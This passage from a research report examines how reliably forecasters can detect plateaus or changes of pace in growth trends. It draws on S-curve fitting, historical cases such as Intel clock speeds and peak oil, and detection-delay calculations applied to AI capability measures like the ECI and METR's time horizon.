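The two statements of the rule differ slightly in confidence, but either would be useful to a planner. If the fitted ceiling is 100, the true one very probably lies between about 80 and 120. This is much more accurate than what Cook's software achieved with data up to the inflection point. Noise can explain much of the difference, since Cook's errors were a fixed 5% of the ceiling and obscured the earliest points.

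Marinakis and Walsh (2021) are more sceptical and trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint, according to Modis's contribution to *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a very large review that was later revised. Modis answers them with the tables. His rule of thumb doesn't contradict them, however, because it applies only from the midpoint onward. They disagree about the first half of the curve, where the tables still give an error bar and Marinakis and Walsh would accept no estimate.

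Which side to believe depends mostly on whether the forecaster knows that the process is logistic. Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data they had drawn from logistic curves, so their error bars account for measurement noise but not for uncertainty about the curve's shape. Modis considers this justified because he regards logistic growth as a natural law that applies wherever something that can multiply competes for a limited resource. In a 1992 book, excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), he writes that for such processes "the theory is fundamental" and that forecasters should attribute deviations to how they used the model.

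That position is reasonable for bacteria in a dish, but it is harder to defend when nobody can say what is multiplying or what resource is limited, as seems to be the case with METR's time horizon. Modis also accepts a logistic curve if the data already fit a large section of one well, but a forecaster who wants an early warning does not have that much data. Even with the right type of curve, the forecaster must still choose what to fit it to. For Microsoft, Modis got dramatically different forecasts from quarterly revenue and from the running total of that revenue.

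Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of growth curves that are identical until half the ceiling and then separate. Suppose a curve follows the logistic equation, with a ceiling of 100, until it reaches 50. By then the damping term has fallen from 1 to one half. If it keeps falling at the same rate per unit of growth, the curve levels off at 100. If it falls twice as fast, the curve levels off at 75, and if it falls a third as fast, at 200. If it stays at one half, the curve keeps growing exponentially at half its original rate and never levels off. Even perfect measurements up to 50 could not distinguish between these outcomes, and the error bar from 80 to 120 includes only the ceiling of 100.

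Such changes in damping are plausible. Early buyers of a new product tend to be enthusiasts, and their behaviour may reveal little about how many other households will ever want it. If different causes slow growth early and late, measuring the early cause gives no information about the late one.

There is also some evidence that real technologies do not follow the logistic curve exactly. Wagenvoort and colleagues compiled 120 histories of technology adoption and found that an asymmetric relative of it fitted better:

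y′ = k (1 − (y/L)^β) y, with β ≈ 2/3

With β = 1 this is the logistic equation. The smaller exponent makes damping appear sooner, which could help early warning, but it also changes the ceiling that a given slowdown implies. If growth has fallen 10% below its original rate, a logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is ten times the current level. The asymmetric curve is at only about 3% of its ceiling, which is about 32 times the current level. A forecaster who measured the slowdown perfectly but chose the wrong curve would still be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of about three.

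### Adding knowledge from outside the curve

Sandberg and colleagues suggest several ways to improve forecasts, most of which add information that the early data lack. If the growth rate is known from another source, the fit has one fewer constant to estimate. In their test, knowing the growth rate moved the average estimate of the ceiling from 0.88 to 1.04 times its true value. The gain is modest, as expected, because early data already determine the growth rate fairly well.

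An S-curve is much easier to fit when its ceiling is known. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and the share of households with a refrigerator cannot exceed 100%. With the ceiling L fixed, the logarithm of y/(L − y) is a straight line in time, and a simple regression gives both the growth rate and the date of the inflection point. This works for a benchmark with a maximum score. The time horizon and the ECI have no known maximum, so using the method there would require working out a ceiling from the causes of AI progress.

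A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling from the symmetry of the logistic curve, whose second half mirrors its first. This requires data from beyond the inflection point and, again, growth that follows a symmetrical curve.

Wagenvoort measures the bias and corrects for it. The method takes the growth rate and noise from a first fit, simulates many curves with the same properties, and compares the ceilings estimated from those curves with their known ceilings. It then divides the original estimate by the average ratio of estimated to known ceiling. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, this raised the median estimate from 40% of the true value to about 100%, and the middle half of the corrected estimates ran from 60% to 125%. But the test used simulated data with exactly the kind of curve and noise that the method assumes, and performance fell when Wagenvoort doubled the noise. The noise in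 the solar data is about five times the level in the successful test.

Past technologies can supply the shape of the curve. Wagenvoort and colleagues used their 120 histories to set the asymmetry in advance, then forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single line. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold spread. Forecasts of a rising curve's later course can probably be only about this precise, even with a century or more of data on other technologies.

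Sandberg and colleagues' last suggestion is to treat the fitted ceiling as a lower bound. This is sensible given the bias described above, but the fitted ceiling can still be too high. In Wagenvoort's simulation, with data up to 5% of the ceiling, about a quarter of the estimates from non-linear least squares were at least 20 times the true ceiling. A lower bound also can't be used to detect an approaching plateau, only to give some assurance that one is not yet close.

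For a logistic curve, the damping term can rule out an imminent plateau without any estimate of the ceiling. If the curve is still growing at 80% or more of its original percentage rate, it has reached at most 20% of its ceiling. At least a fivefold rise remains, and the inflection point is at least two early doubling times away, or fourteen months if the doubling time is seven months. If growth depends instead on a resource that runs out suddenly, it can continue at its full original rate until the month it collapses.

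## Have forecasters recognised past plateaus in time?

Researchers test S-curves on real data, rather than simulations, by running hindcasts that compare several models. These comparisons score each model by its average error, so a model can score well without ever detecting a plateau. Individual technologies that stalled, or only seemed to, offer more direct evidence, but there are far fewer such cases.

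### Competitions between growth curves

S-curves suit telephone networks well, because only so many people in a country want a line. In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted 17 models to 25 series on telephone penetration in 15 countries, using 20 years of data to forecast the next 10 or 11. The logistic curve, the Gompertz curve and the local logistic variant significantly outperformed more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. The elaborate models may have overfitted because of their extra constants, as with the Nordhaus formula for costs.

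The local logistic keeps the usual growth rate k and ceiling L but starts each forecast from the latest observation, y(t):

y(t + τ) = L / (1 + (L/y(t) − 1) e^(−kτ))

An ordinary fitted curve can miss the last data point and carry that error into the forecast. The local version avoids this, as does the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for costs.

A forecaster still has to choose a curve before knowing which one will prove accurate. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam sorted 29 published models into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They tested the models on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. Measures of fit and stability made it easier to choose a class than to choose the best model. In a passage quoted in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Meade and Islam warned that measures of fit "alone give inadequate guidance". Averaging the forecasts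 of several models tended to beat the individual models. Averaging reduces the harm from choosing the wrong model, but it makes any warning of a plateau less clear. If one curve levels off at 100 and another at 400, their average levels off at 250, which neither curve predicts.

In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam later condensed the research on how innovations spread into four principles. No single model is best for every process, and simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones. Forecasts that use one fixed ceiling, estimated from the data, are hard to beat, and a model's short-term forecasts are a good sign of whether it is appropriate. Young had reached a similar view of the first principle in 1993 after comparing nine growth curves, and recommended using the characteristics of the data to choose a curve before fitting any.

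The principle about fixed ceilings seems to conflict with the difficulty of estimating the ceiling, L, from data. But L can be easier to estimate for telephone penetration, which has a natural limit and for which 20 years of data can cover much of the curve. Checking short-term forecasts is also good practice, though it cannot distinguish between curves that coincide now and diverge later.

### What happens when the data are early

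*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model, an S-curve in which some people adopt independently and others imitate them, to 33 quarters of data on home solar adoption. Its forecasts of new adopters over the next five quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of individual households' decisions. The paper attributes the Bass model's error to the fact that adoption had barely begun, so the data did not yet have the S-shape that the model fits.

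The fitted constants show how early it was. With a coefficient p = 0.0005 for independent adoption and q = 0.0464 for imitation, new adoptions per quarter peak at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) ≈ 96 quarters

The inflection point of the fitted curve therefore lay almost 16 years after the data ended. At the end of the data, the curve had reached only about 4% of its ceiling. Early fits often place the inflection point too close to the present. This one did not, but its forecasts were still poor.

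A larger test used research activity instead of adoption. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) counted the papers uploaded to a preprint server each month in 148 fields. It fitted S-curves to the first third or the first two-thirds of each series and forecast the next three years. For comparison, it used ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts from recent values and recent errors.

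| Average percentage error | S-curve | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 36% | 38% |
| Mean | 985% | 50% |

The typical forecasts were about equally good, but a few S-curve forecasts were absurd. In fields with little growth so far, the software could place the start of an exponential boom just after the last observation. Doing so did not worsen the fit to the existing data, so some of the worst forecasts came from curves that matched the past very well.

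Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer ARIMA, but their results for the later forecasts are more favourable to S-curves. In the smaller group of fields they set aside for testing, S-curves fitted to two-thirds of the record had a mean error of 35%, against 50% for ARIMA. S-curves performed poorly almost only when fitted to the first third of the record, when an early warning would be most valuable.

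They also trained a neural network on the histories of other fields. Its mean error in the test fields was 41.5%, compared with 55% for ARIMA, although the medians were nearly the same. In some series the network correctly forecast slowing growth where ARIMA projected continued acceleration. This is modest evidence that a method can learn from other series to recognise a coming slowdown. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had counted how many slowdowns the network correctly forecast and how many it forecast that did not occur.

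S-curves can do better when their ceiling is assumed from outside the data. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) forecast the total number of particle accelerators using several assumed ceilings, because nobody knew how large the market would become. The logistic model's average error was 12% on observations from 2007 to 2014 that were not used in the fit, compared with 16% for an exponential and 25% for a straight line. This is only one series, and the margin over the exponential is small.

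The end point is also easier to guess when a new technology is replacing an old one, since use of the old one often falls towards zero. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) compared four growth curves on 25 such declines. The Bass and logistic models were the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat them. MacRae also asked an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience to forecast 12 of the declines. Their pooled forecasts beat every curve when they saw the data as a table, but not when they saw a graph.

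### Is a flat stretch a plateau or a wait?

Most of these competitions concern how many people use a technology. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracks how well technologies perform, which is closer to AI capability. It uses 804 yearly observations on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. For each year it records the best product on sale, such as the lamp that gave the most light per watt.

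They proposed a model called Step And Wait (SAW), in which performance stays flat for a while, jumps and then stays flat again. It estimates both the size of the next jump and the wait before it. Without the variables that adjust for matters such as the number of competing technologies, the formula for the wait is

expected wait = K (c + W) / (K n + a − 1)

Here n is the number of past jumps and W is the total time spent waiting for them. The constants K, a and c come from data on the other technologies, so the estimate for a technology with no history depends entirely on those data. As a technology accumulates jumps, its estimate approaches W/n, its own average wait.

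Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series and compared the Step and Wait (SAW) model with eight others, including exponential, logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves. SAW predicted better than the traditional methods. Moore's and Kryder's exponential laws did not hold for all technologies, even within one market. Where more technologies competed, jumps in performance tended to be smaller and the waits between them longer.

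SAW has no ceiling, so it always predicts another jump. It also measures the wait from the last jump, without adjusting for how long performance has already been flat, so it cannot distinguish a plateau from a wait that is longer than predicted. SAW's success suggests that flat stretches are a normal part of progress and, by themselves, weak evidence of a plateau. But the researchers were testing their own model, and recording only the best product on sale produces flat stretches even when laboratories improve steadily. The same applies to a record of the best AI model so far, such as the one that did not change between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

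The body of evidence is small. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* found 25 relevant studies among 5,498 search results, and it notes that no method is generally accepted as the best. None of the competitions described here scored the models on how soon they detected a plateau.

### Three trends that did break

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's fastest chip for personal computers ran at 66 megahertz in March 1993 and at 3.06 gigahertz in November 2002, a doubling every 21 months. The table compares that trend with later chips and a few earlier ones.

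| Date | Fastest Intel PC chip (GHz) | Trend (GHz) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −20% |
| March 2000 | 1.0 | 1.06 | −6% |
| August 2001 | 2.0 | 1.86 | +7% |
| November 2002 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 0% |
| November 2003 | 3.2 | 4.5 | −30% |
| November 2004 | 3.8 | 6.8 | −44% |
| November 2005 | 3.8 | 10.1 | −62% |

Earlier chips had strayed from the trend by up to about 20%, so the shortfall first exceeded ordinary variation in late 2003. Intel dropped its next single-core design in May 2004 and its planned 4-gigahertz chip that October, and turned to chips with several processing cores. The company changed course less than two years after its last chip on trend. The break also lasted, as Intel's fastest chips had only just passed 6 gigahertz two decades later.

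Engineers knew beforehand why clock speeds would stop rising, but Intel did not foresee when. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat per unit of area under control. At very small sizes, current leaks through transistors even when they are off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage worse. Higher clock speeds then produce more heat than a cheap fan can remove. Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that chips on the existing path would approach the power density of a nuclear reactor within a few years. Yet Intel expected the design behind the Pentium 4 to reach about 10 gigahertz.

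The break also appeared in only one measure. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to add cores. A forecaster who tracked transistor counts would have seen nothing unusual in 2004.

Hard disks slowed less abruptly, and sources disagreed about the trend itself. Sood and colleagues cite one version of Kryder's law in which the amount of data per square inch of disk grew 1,000-fold every 10.5 years. Another source they cite put the growth at 60% a year. Over ten years these rates give about a 720-fold and a 110-fold rise, so a density that matched the slower trend would be far below the faster one.

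By the late 2000s hard-disk density was growing about 40% a year. In 2009 Mark Kryder, after whom the law is named, and Chang Soo Kim projected that at this rate a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold over 14 terabytes in 2020. In 2020 such drives held about 2 terabytes. Growth had fallen to roughly 10 to 15% a year soon after 2010. Two years of growth at 15% instead of 40% leave density a third below trend, so the break was probably visible around 2012. By then industry analysts were forecasting growth of about 20% a year, which was still too optimistic. Floods in Thailand in late 2011 had damaged disk factories and pushed up prices, so anyone who followed cost per gigabyte had a plausible reason to think the slowdown was temporary.

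Researchers had long worried about the physical limit behind the slowdown. Each bit occupies a patch of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. In 1997 researchers calculated that this would stop progress at about 36 gigabits per square inch. Within a decade, drives on sale stored data at several times that density, because engineers had improved the materials and learned to magnetise the bits vertically. The researchers had identified the right cause but predicted the slowdown more than ten years too early. A company that had acted on their figure would have abandoned a technology with years of rapid growth left.

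The speed of airliners shows how much the choice of measure matters. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. Speed had doubled every 15 years, and at that rate it would have reached about 2,000 by 1976. Concorde entered service that year and cruised at more than 2,100. A chart of the fastest airliner in service would have shown the trend intact, although almost every passenger was still flying at the speed of the 707, as passengers do today.

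Engineers had long known that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but many in the industry still expected passengers to go supersonic, and Boeing designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once they did. The decisive obstacle was economic, because supersonic aircraft burned too much fuel per passenger and their sonic booms made them unwelcome over land. The United States Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, thirteen years after the 707 entered service and five years before Concorde did. A forecaster tracking airlines' orders would have recognised the plateau much earlier than one tracking only the speed record.

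### Plateaus that went away

The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, but it stopped falling from about 2003 to 2008. After those five flat years, modules cost about 1.65 times as much as the old trend implied. Solar prices had always been volatile, however. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar modules. With 25 earlier yearly changes, and including the small-sample correction and the carry-over of shocks, their model gives a five-year forecast a standard error of a factor of about 1.65. The apparent plateau was therefore only about one standard error from the forecast and stayed within the range of ordinary noise.

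The industry understood the cause at the time. German subsidies had raised demand for modules faster than suppliers could purify silicon, and the spot price of purified silicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. That price made new silicon plants very profitable. Once enough of them were running, the price of silicon collapsed, and by 2012 module prices had fallen to about a quarter of their 2008 level. Observers in 2008 who knew about the new plants had good reason to expect module prices to fall again, though someone looking only at those prices could reasonably have suspected a plateau.

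Forecasts of peak oil have a longer record of failure. In these forecasts, the total amount of oil extracted to date follows an S-curve, so yearly production peaks at the curve's inflection point. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. He took the curve's ceiling from geologists' estimates of recoverable oil instead of fitting it to the production data. For the United States, an estimate of 150 billion barrels implied a peak around 1965, and an estimate of 200 billion implied a peak around 1970.

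American oil production did peak in 1970, and for almost forty years the prediction was probably the most impressive plateau forecast on record. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 level. The world forecast failed outright. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a steady stream of later papers that also predicted an imminent global peak while production went on rising. Not all of these papers fitted an S-curve directly, but most had good data and a sound premise, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

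World crude production seemed to level off after 2005 at around 75 million barrels a day, even as prices rose steeply. In 2012 the scientists James Murray and David King argued in *Nature* that oil's tipping point had passed. Production had really been flat for several years, and they had a physical reason for it. But by 2018 production was above 80 million barrels a day, so their conclusion was wrong, at least for that decade.

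Forecasters made a similar mistake with COVID-19 over a much shorter period. *Sigmoids behaving badly* cites a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, recorded cases had reached at least ten times that number. Early in the pandemic, lockdowns and caution slowed the spread in many places, and fitting an S-curve assumes that such slowing means the total is approaching its ceiling. Growth returned when people resumed contact and as new waves arrived.

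### What separated the real plateaus from the false ones?

The table gives the dates for the five technological cases. Most are approximate, and the hard disk dates depend on which trend one uses as the baseline.

| Case | Last year on trend | Outside ordinary noise | Recognition | Cause foreseen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Heat | Near-plateau |
| Hard-disk density | 2010 | 2012 | 2012 | Unstable magnetic grains | Slowdown |
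| Airliner speed | 1958 for most, 1976 for the fastest | About 1970 for most | 1971 | Drag and fuel use | Plateau |
| Solar module prices | 2003 | Never | Shortage identified while it lasted | Limited silicon supply | False |
| World oil production | 2005 | Unclear, as the baseline is disputed | Repeated claims from 1956 | Finite reserves | False so far |

Neither a known cause nor the length of the flat stretch separates real plateaus from false alarms. The peak-oil forecasters were wrong despite having an excellent causal argument, and the magnetic limit on hard disks led to a false alarm in 1997 before it led to a real slowdown. Solar prices were flat for about five years before they resumed falling, while Intel took less than two years to conclude that clock speeds would not resume rising.

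A better guide is what happened when people spent more to end a plateau. When silicon and oil were scarce, high prices gave producers the incentive and the money to end the plateau by building new plants and drilling in shale. Spending more on clock speeds increased them very little, and the money was better spent on additional cores. Airlines could buy supersonic planes but could not find enough passengers to cover the cost. In both of these cases, the people who had been funding the trend stopped, and this was visible in cancelled products and missing orders before the long-run curve flattened.

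Hard disks fit this explanation less well. Customers wanted more storage throughout, and manufacturers spent more than a decade developing disks that use a laser to heat each spot as they write to it. Progress was still slow. Someone who expected high demand to restore the old trend, as it did for solar, would have been wrong for many years.

These five cases can suggest a rule but can't establish one. If all five had fitted the rule and had been drawn at random from all apparent plateaus, we could say with 95% confidence that it holds in more than 55% of cases, since a rule that works 55% of the time gets five out of five right in about one trial in twenty. If hard disks count as a failure, the figure drops to 34%. But nobody drew the cases at random. They are famous because they ended clearly, and the explanation came after the outcomes. A fair test would list every technology whose engineers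 had named a limit in advance, including those that passed it without anyone noticing, then count how many stalled and measure how far off the predicted dates were.

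## How long can a slowdown last before the data show it?

Intel's clock speeds left their old trend within about a year, while solar prices stayed flat for five years without clearly leaving theirs. This was mostly because clock speeds had always stayed closer to their trend than solar prices had. The detection delay, or the time a statistical test takes to detect a slowdown after it starts, therefore depends on how large the change is compared with ordinary variation. It also depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong.

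### Delay against false alarms

A false alarm is a signal of slowdown when the underlying trend has not changed. Reacting to every weak year produces many false alarms, but waiting for overwhelming evidence delays the detection of a real slowdown. Statisticians usually balance the two risks by fixing two probabilities. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the trend has not changed. Its power is the chance that it detects a real change, and 80% is a common target.

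Those probabilities apply to a single test on a date chosen in advance, but people who follow AI check the data again whenever a new model appears. Testing a growing set of data ten times, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

Sequential methods allow for repeated looks. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running total of how far growth has fallen short:

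new total = old total + shortfall − allowance, or zero if that is negative

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on average, with a volatility K (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks) of 0.24. Suppose an observer wants to know whether that rate has halved to 0.25. Each year the observer subtracts the actual fall from 0.50 to get the shortfall, subtracts an allowance of 0.125 (half the change of interest), and adds the result to a running total. The allowance pulls the total back towards zero while the old trend holds. The observer raises the alarm when the total passes 0.48, which is twice the volatility. The yearly falls in this table are invented, with a slowdown that begins in year 4.

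| Year | Fall in log cost | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.225 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.525 |

The weak second year adds a little to the total, and the third year cancels that increase. From year 4 the shortfalls build up, and the alarm goes off at the end of year 6.

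A lower threshold would have given an earlier alarm, at a price. For the same transistor figures, a standard approximation gives these averages.

| Threshold | Years between false alarms | Years to recognise a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 0.48 | 42 | 4.3 |
| 0.72 | 130 | 6.2 |
| 0.96 | 390 | 8.1 |

Each step up the table shortens the delay by about two years but makes false alarms roughly three times as frequent. With data this noisy, no threshold gives an alarm that is both prompt and reliable.

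### If shocks accumulate

A simple formula shows what determines the delay. The formula and the estimates that follow are this report's own calculations, based on textbook statistics and published volatilities. They assume a single test at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

Let d be the fall in the yearly growth rate. If costs follow a random walk with drift, each yearly change is the drift plus an independent shock of size K. The average change over T years then has a standard error of K/√T. A two-sided 5% test needs the average to lie 1.96 standard errors from the old drift. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So d must equal 2.8K/√T, which gives

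T = (2.8K/d)² years

| | Drift | K | Growth rate halves | Progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 7 years | 2 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 22 years | 6 years |

A slowdown in DRAM takes three times as long to detect, mostly because DRAM is more volatile. Doubling the noise quadruples the delay, and so does halving the size of the change.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. With the carry-over value that Farmer and Lafond fitted, the delays nearly double. A test that looks only for slowdowns would shorten the delays by about a fifth.

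The figures also assume that the observer knows the old drift exactly. An observer who has to estimate it from m earlier years needs a longer delay T, where T₀ is the delay from the first formula:

1/T = 1/T₀ − 1/m

With twenty years of data from before the slowdown, the delay in detecting a halving of transistor growth rises from 7 years to 11. For DRAM, twenty years are too few to estimate the old trend precisely enough. The right-hand side is negative, so the test never reaches 80% power, however long the slowdown lasts.

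### If errors scatter around a line

The answer changes completely if the noise does not accumulate. Suppose that progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that each observation misses the line by an independent error with standard deviation s. A model that lands above the line then has no effect on where the next one lands. With r observations a year, spread evenly over T years, the slope of a fitted line has a standard error of s√12/(√r × T^(3/2)). Setting d equal to 2.8 of these standard errors gives

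T = (2.8s√12 / (d√r))^(2/3) years

If an AI measure's doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, growth falls from 3 doublings a year to 1.5, so d is 1.5. If s is half a doubling and twelve models a year supply data, the slowdown takes about 11 months to show. A complete stop would take about 7 months.

In both models, the gap between the old trend and the actual level widens by d every year. The noise around a fixed line stays the same size, so the gap soon becomes detectable. In a random walk, the noise grows in proportion to the square root of time, so the gap takes much longer to detect. Doubling the noise multiplies the delay by 1.6 for a fixed line and by 4 for a random walk.

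### How noisy are the AI curves?

Public data allow rough estimates of both kinds of noise. The first series is the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models for that period. The second series is the record for METR's time horizon from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using 13 values that Epoch AI reprints. All figures below are calculated from these lists.

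| | ECI record | Time horizon record |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 14 points | 2.1 doublings |
| Scatter around the line, s | 1.2 points | 0.37 doublings |
| Volatility, K | 4 points | 0.8 doublings |
| Records per year, r | 7 | 4.4 |
| Delay for a halving, errors around a line | 9 months | 17 months |
| Delay for a halving, accumulating shocks | 31 months | 55 months |
| Delay for a stop, errors around a line | 5 to 6 months | 10 months |
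| Delay for a stop, accumulating shocks | 8 months | 14 months |

The delay in detecting a halving of the growth rate varies by a factor of about three depending on the noise model, before allowing for uncertainty about the old trend. If the data scatter around a line, this uncertainty adds only about a week to the ECI delay. If shocks accumulate, the delay is already longer than the 21-month ECI record up to June 2026, so a test against a trend estimated from that record alone would never reach 80% power to detect a halving that began in June 2026.

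The ECI deviations favour the line over the random walk, because a model above the line is no more likely than usual to have a successor above it. But with only 13 models, this evidence is weak. Farmer and Lafond's cost series often had 15 or 20 values, and they considered most of them much too short for the standard test that separates the two kinds of noise. They preferred the random walk because it forecast better across many technologies.

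The interpretation of one later score depends on whether errors around the trend are independent or follow a random walk. Extending the September trend gives an ECI record of about 168 in mid-November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues note is above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The six-point gap is five times the usual scatter around the line, so an observer who assumed independent errors of that size would suspect a faster trend. If the errors follow a random walk, the gap is a shock of about two standard errors, which is unusual but not astonishing, and later scores would continue from the new level. Epoch's own 90% band, which also allows for uncertainty in the scores, reaches about 174.

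### Simulating a change of pace

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on simulated AI data. The paper, written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind and funded by Google DeepMind, also set out the method behind the ECI. Its real data are 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

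Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They needed an anchor because the predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume the roughly linear rise of the best models, which is 0.55 units a year. This rate depends somewhat on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, its 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64. A different selection of benchmarks could therefore look like a modest slowdown, but is unlikely to look like a halving of the growth rate.

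The detection test used simulated models whose capability rose steadily and then began to rise twice as fast. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks. The test estimated the models' capabilities from these scores and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. It counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

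With moderate noise, the method detected the doubled pace within two to three months. This is much faster than the delays in the table above, and the formula for errors around a line shows why. With the paper's example settings of 60 models a year and errors of 0.05 units, the formula gives a delay of about three months for detecting a rise of 0.55 units a year in the growth rate. It also predicts that eight times the noise should make the delay four times as long, and in the simulations it was 4.1 times as long. However, the formula implies that larger accelerations should be much easier to detect, while in the simulations their size made little difference.

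These simulated conditions make a change in pace easier to detect than it would be in reality. An error of 0.05 units is about five weeks of progress, so every simulated model lands close to the trend, whereas many real models are small or cheap and far below the frontier when they are released. The simulated errors are also independent by construction. Finally, the test simulated a doubling of the pace, from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year. Halving the pace changes it by only 0.275 units a year, so that slowdown would take about 1.6 times as long to detect.

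This speed came with frequent false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real change of pace has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period and the method never misses one, an alarm has only about a 23% chance of being real. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, that chance would be 64%. Ho and colleagues recommend using their method to flag possible changes for closer study, and suggest that sequential testing, which includes CUSUM, might reduce the false alarms.

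### How the speed-up of 2024 came to light

The real data contain one probable change of pace, the speed-up of April 2024. The method of Ho and colleagues also found a change in that month, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This was below their threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection.

Epoch AI then examined the break more closely, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Because a line with a bend always fits better than a straight one, Epoch compared the two using two measures that penalise extra constants. Both favoured the bend, by margins equivalent to odds of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. This is decent evidence, but searching through so many dates makes a good fit by chance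 more likely, and the penalties make little allowance for that.

The date of the bend is uncertain. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% range for the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The search also excluded the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, because a bend near the end of the record would rest on very little data. That rule is sensible for historical analysis, but it means the method can't detect the recent changes that a warning system is meant to catch.

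Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a later and broader study, compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, mainly over the next six months. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. In the best fit using a single line with one bend, the bend came five months before the first reasoning model was released. Two years after the change, Epoch could be confident that the pace had changed, but not whether the trend had bent in spring or jumped in autumn.

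The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Progress there may really have been steady, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted that setting. But only about a year of data came before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI says the test had limited power to detect a break. Because the test would probably have missed a change, this result is only weak evidence that progress was steady.

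The time horizon followed a similar course. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first hint of faster growth, in March 2025, was based on six models and was "pretty speculative". METR confirmed the faster growth in early 2026 with a larger set of tasks. So a change that roughly doubled the rate of progress took about a year to suspect and about two years to confirm.

People at the time were no quicker to recognize the change, and were warning of a slowdown during what the data later showed was a speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, was hitting a wall.

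### Irregular releases and missing models

The formulas assume that observations arrive at a steady rate, but companies release AI models when they choose. If the data include only record-setting models and capability stopped rising, there would be no new points to plot, so an observer would have to notice that records had stopped appearing.

If records arrived at random, at the ECI's recent rate of seven a year, the average gap would be about 52 days. Each gap would have a 5% chance of lasting at least five months, so one that long would occur by chance about once every three years. Shorter gaps are very weak evidence of a slowdown. For example, as of 1 September 2026, no newer model in Epoch AI's list had beaten the record that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June, but by mid-November the record was about 11 points higher.

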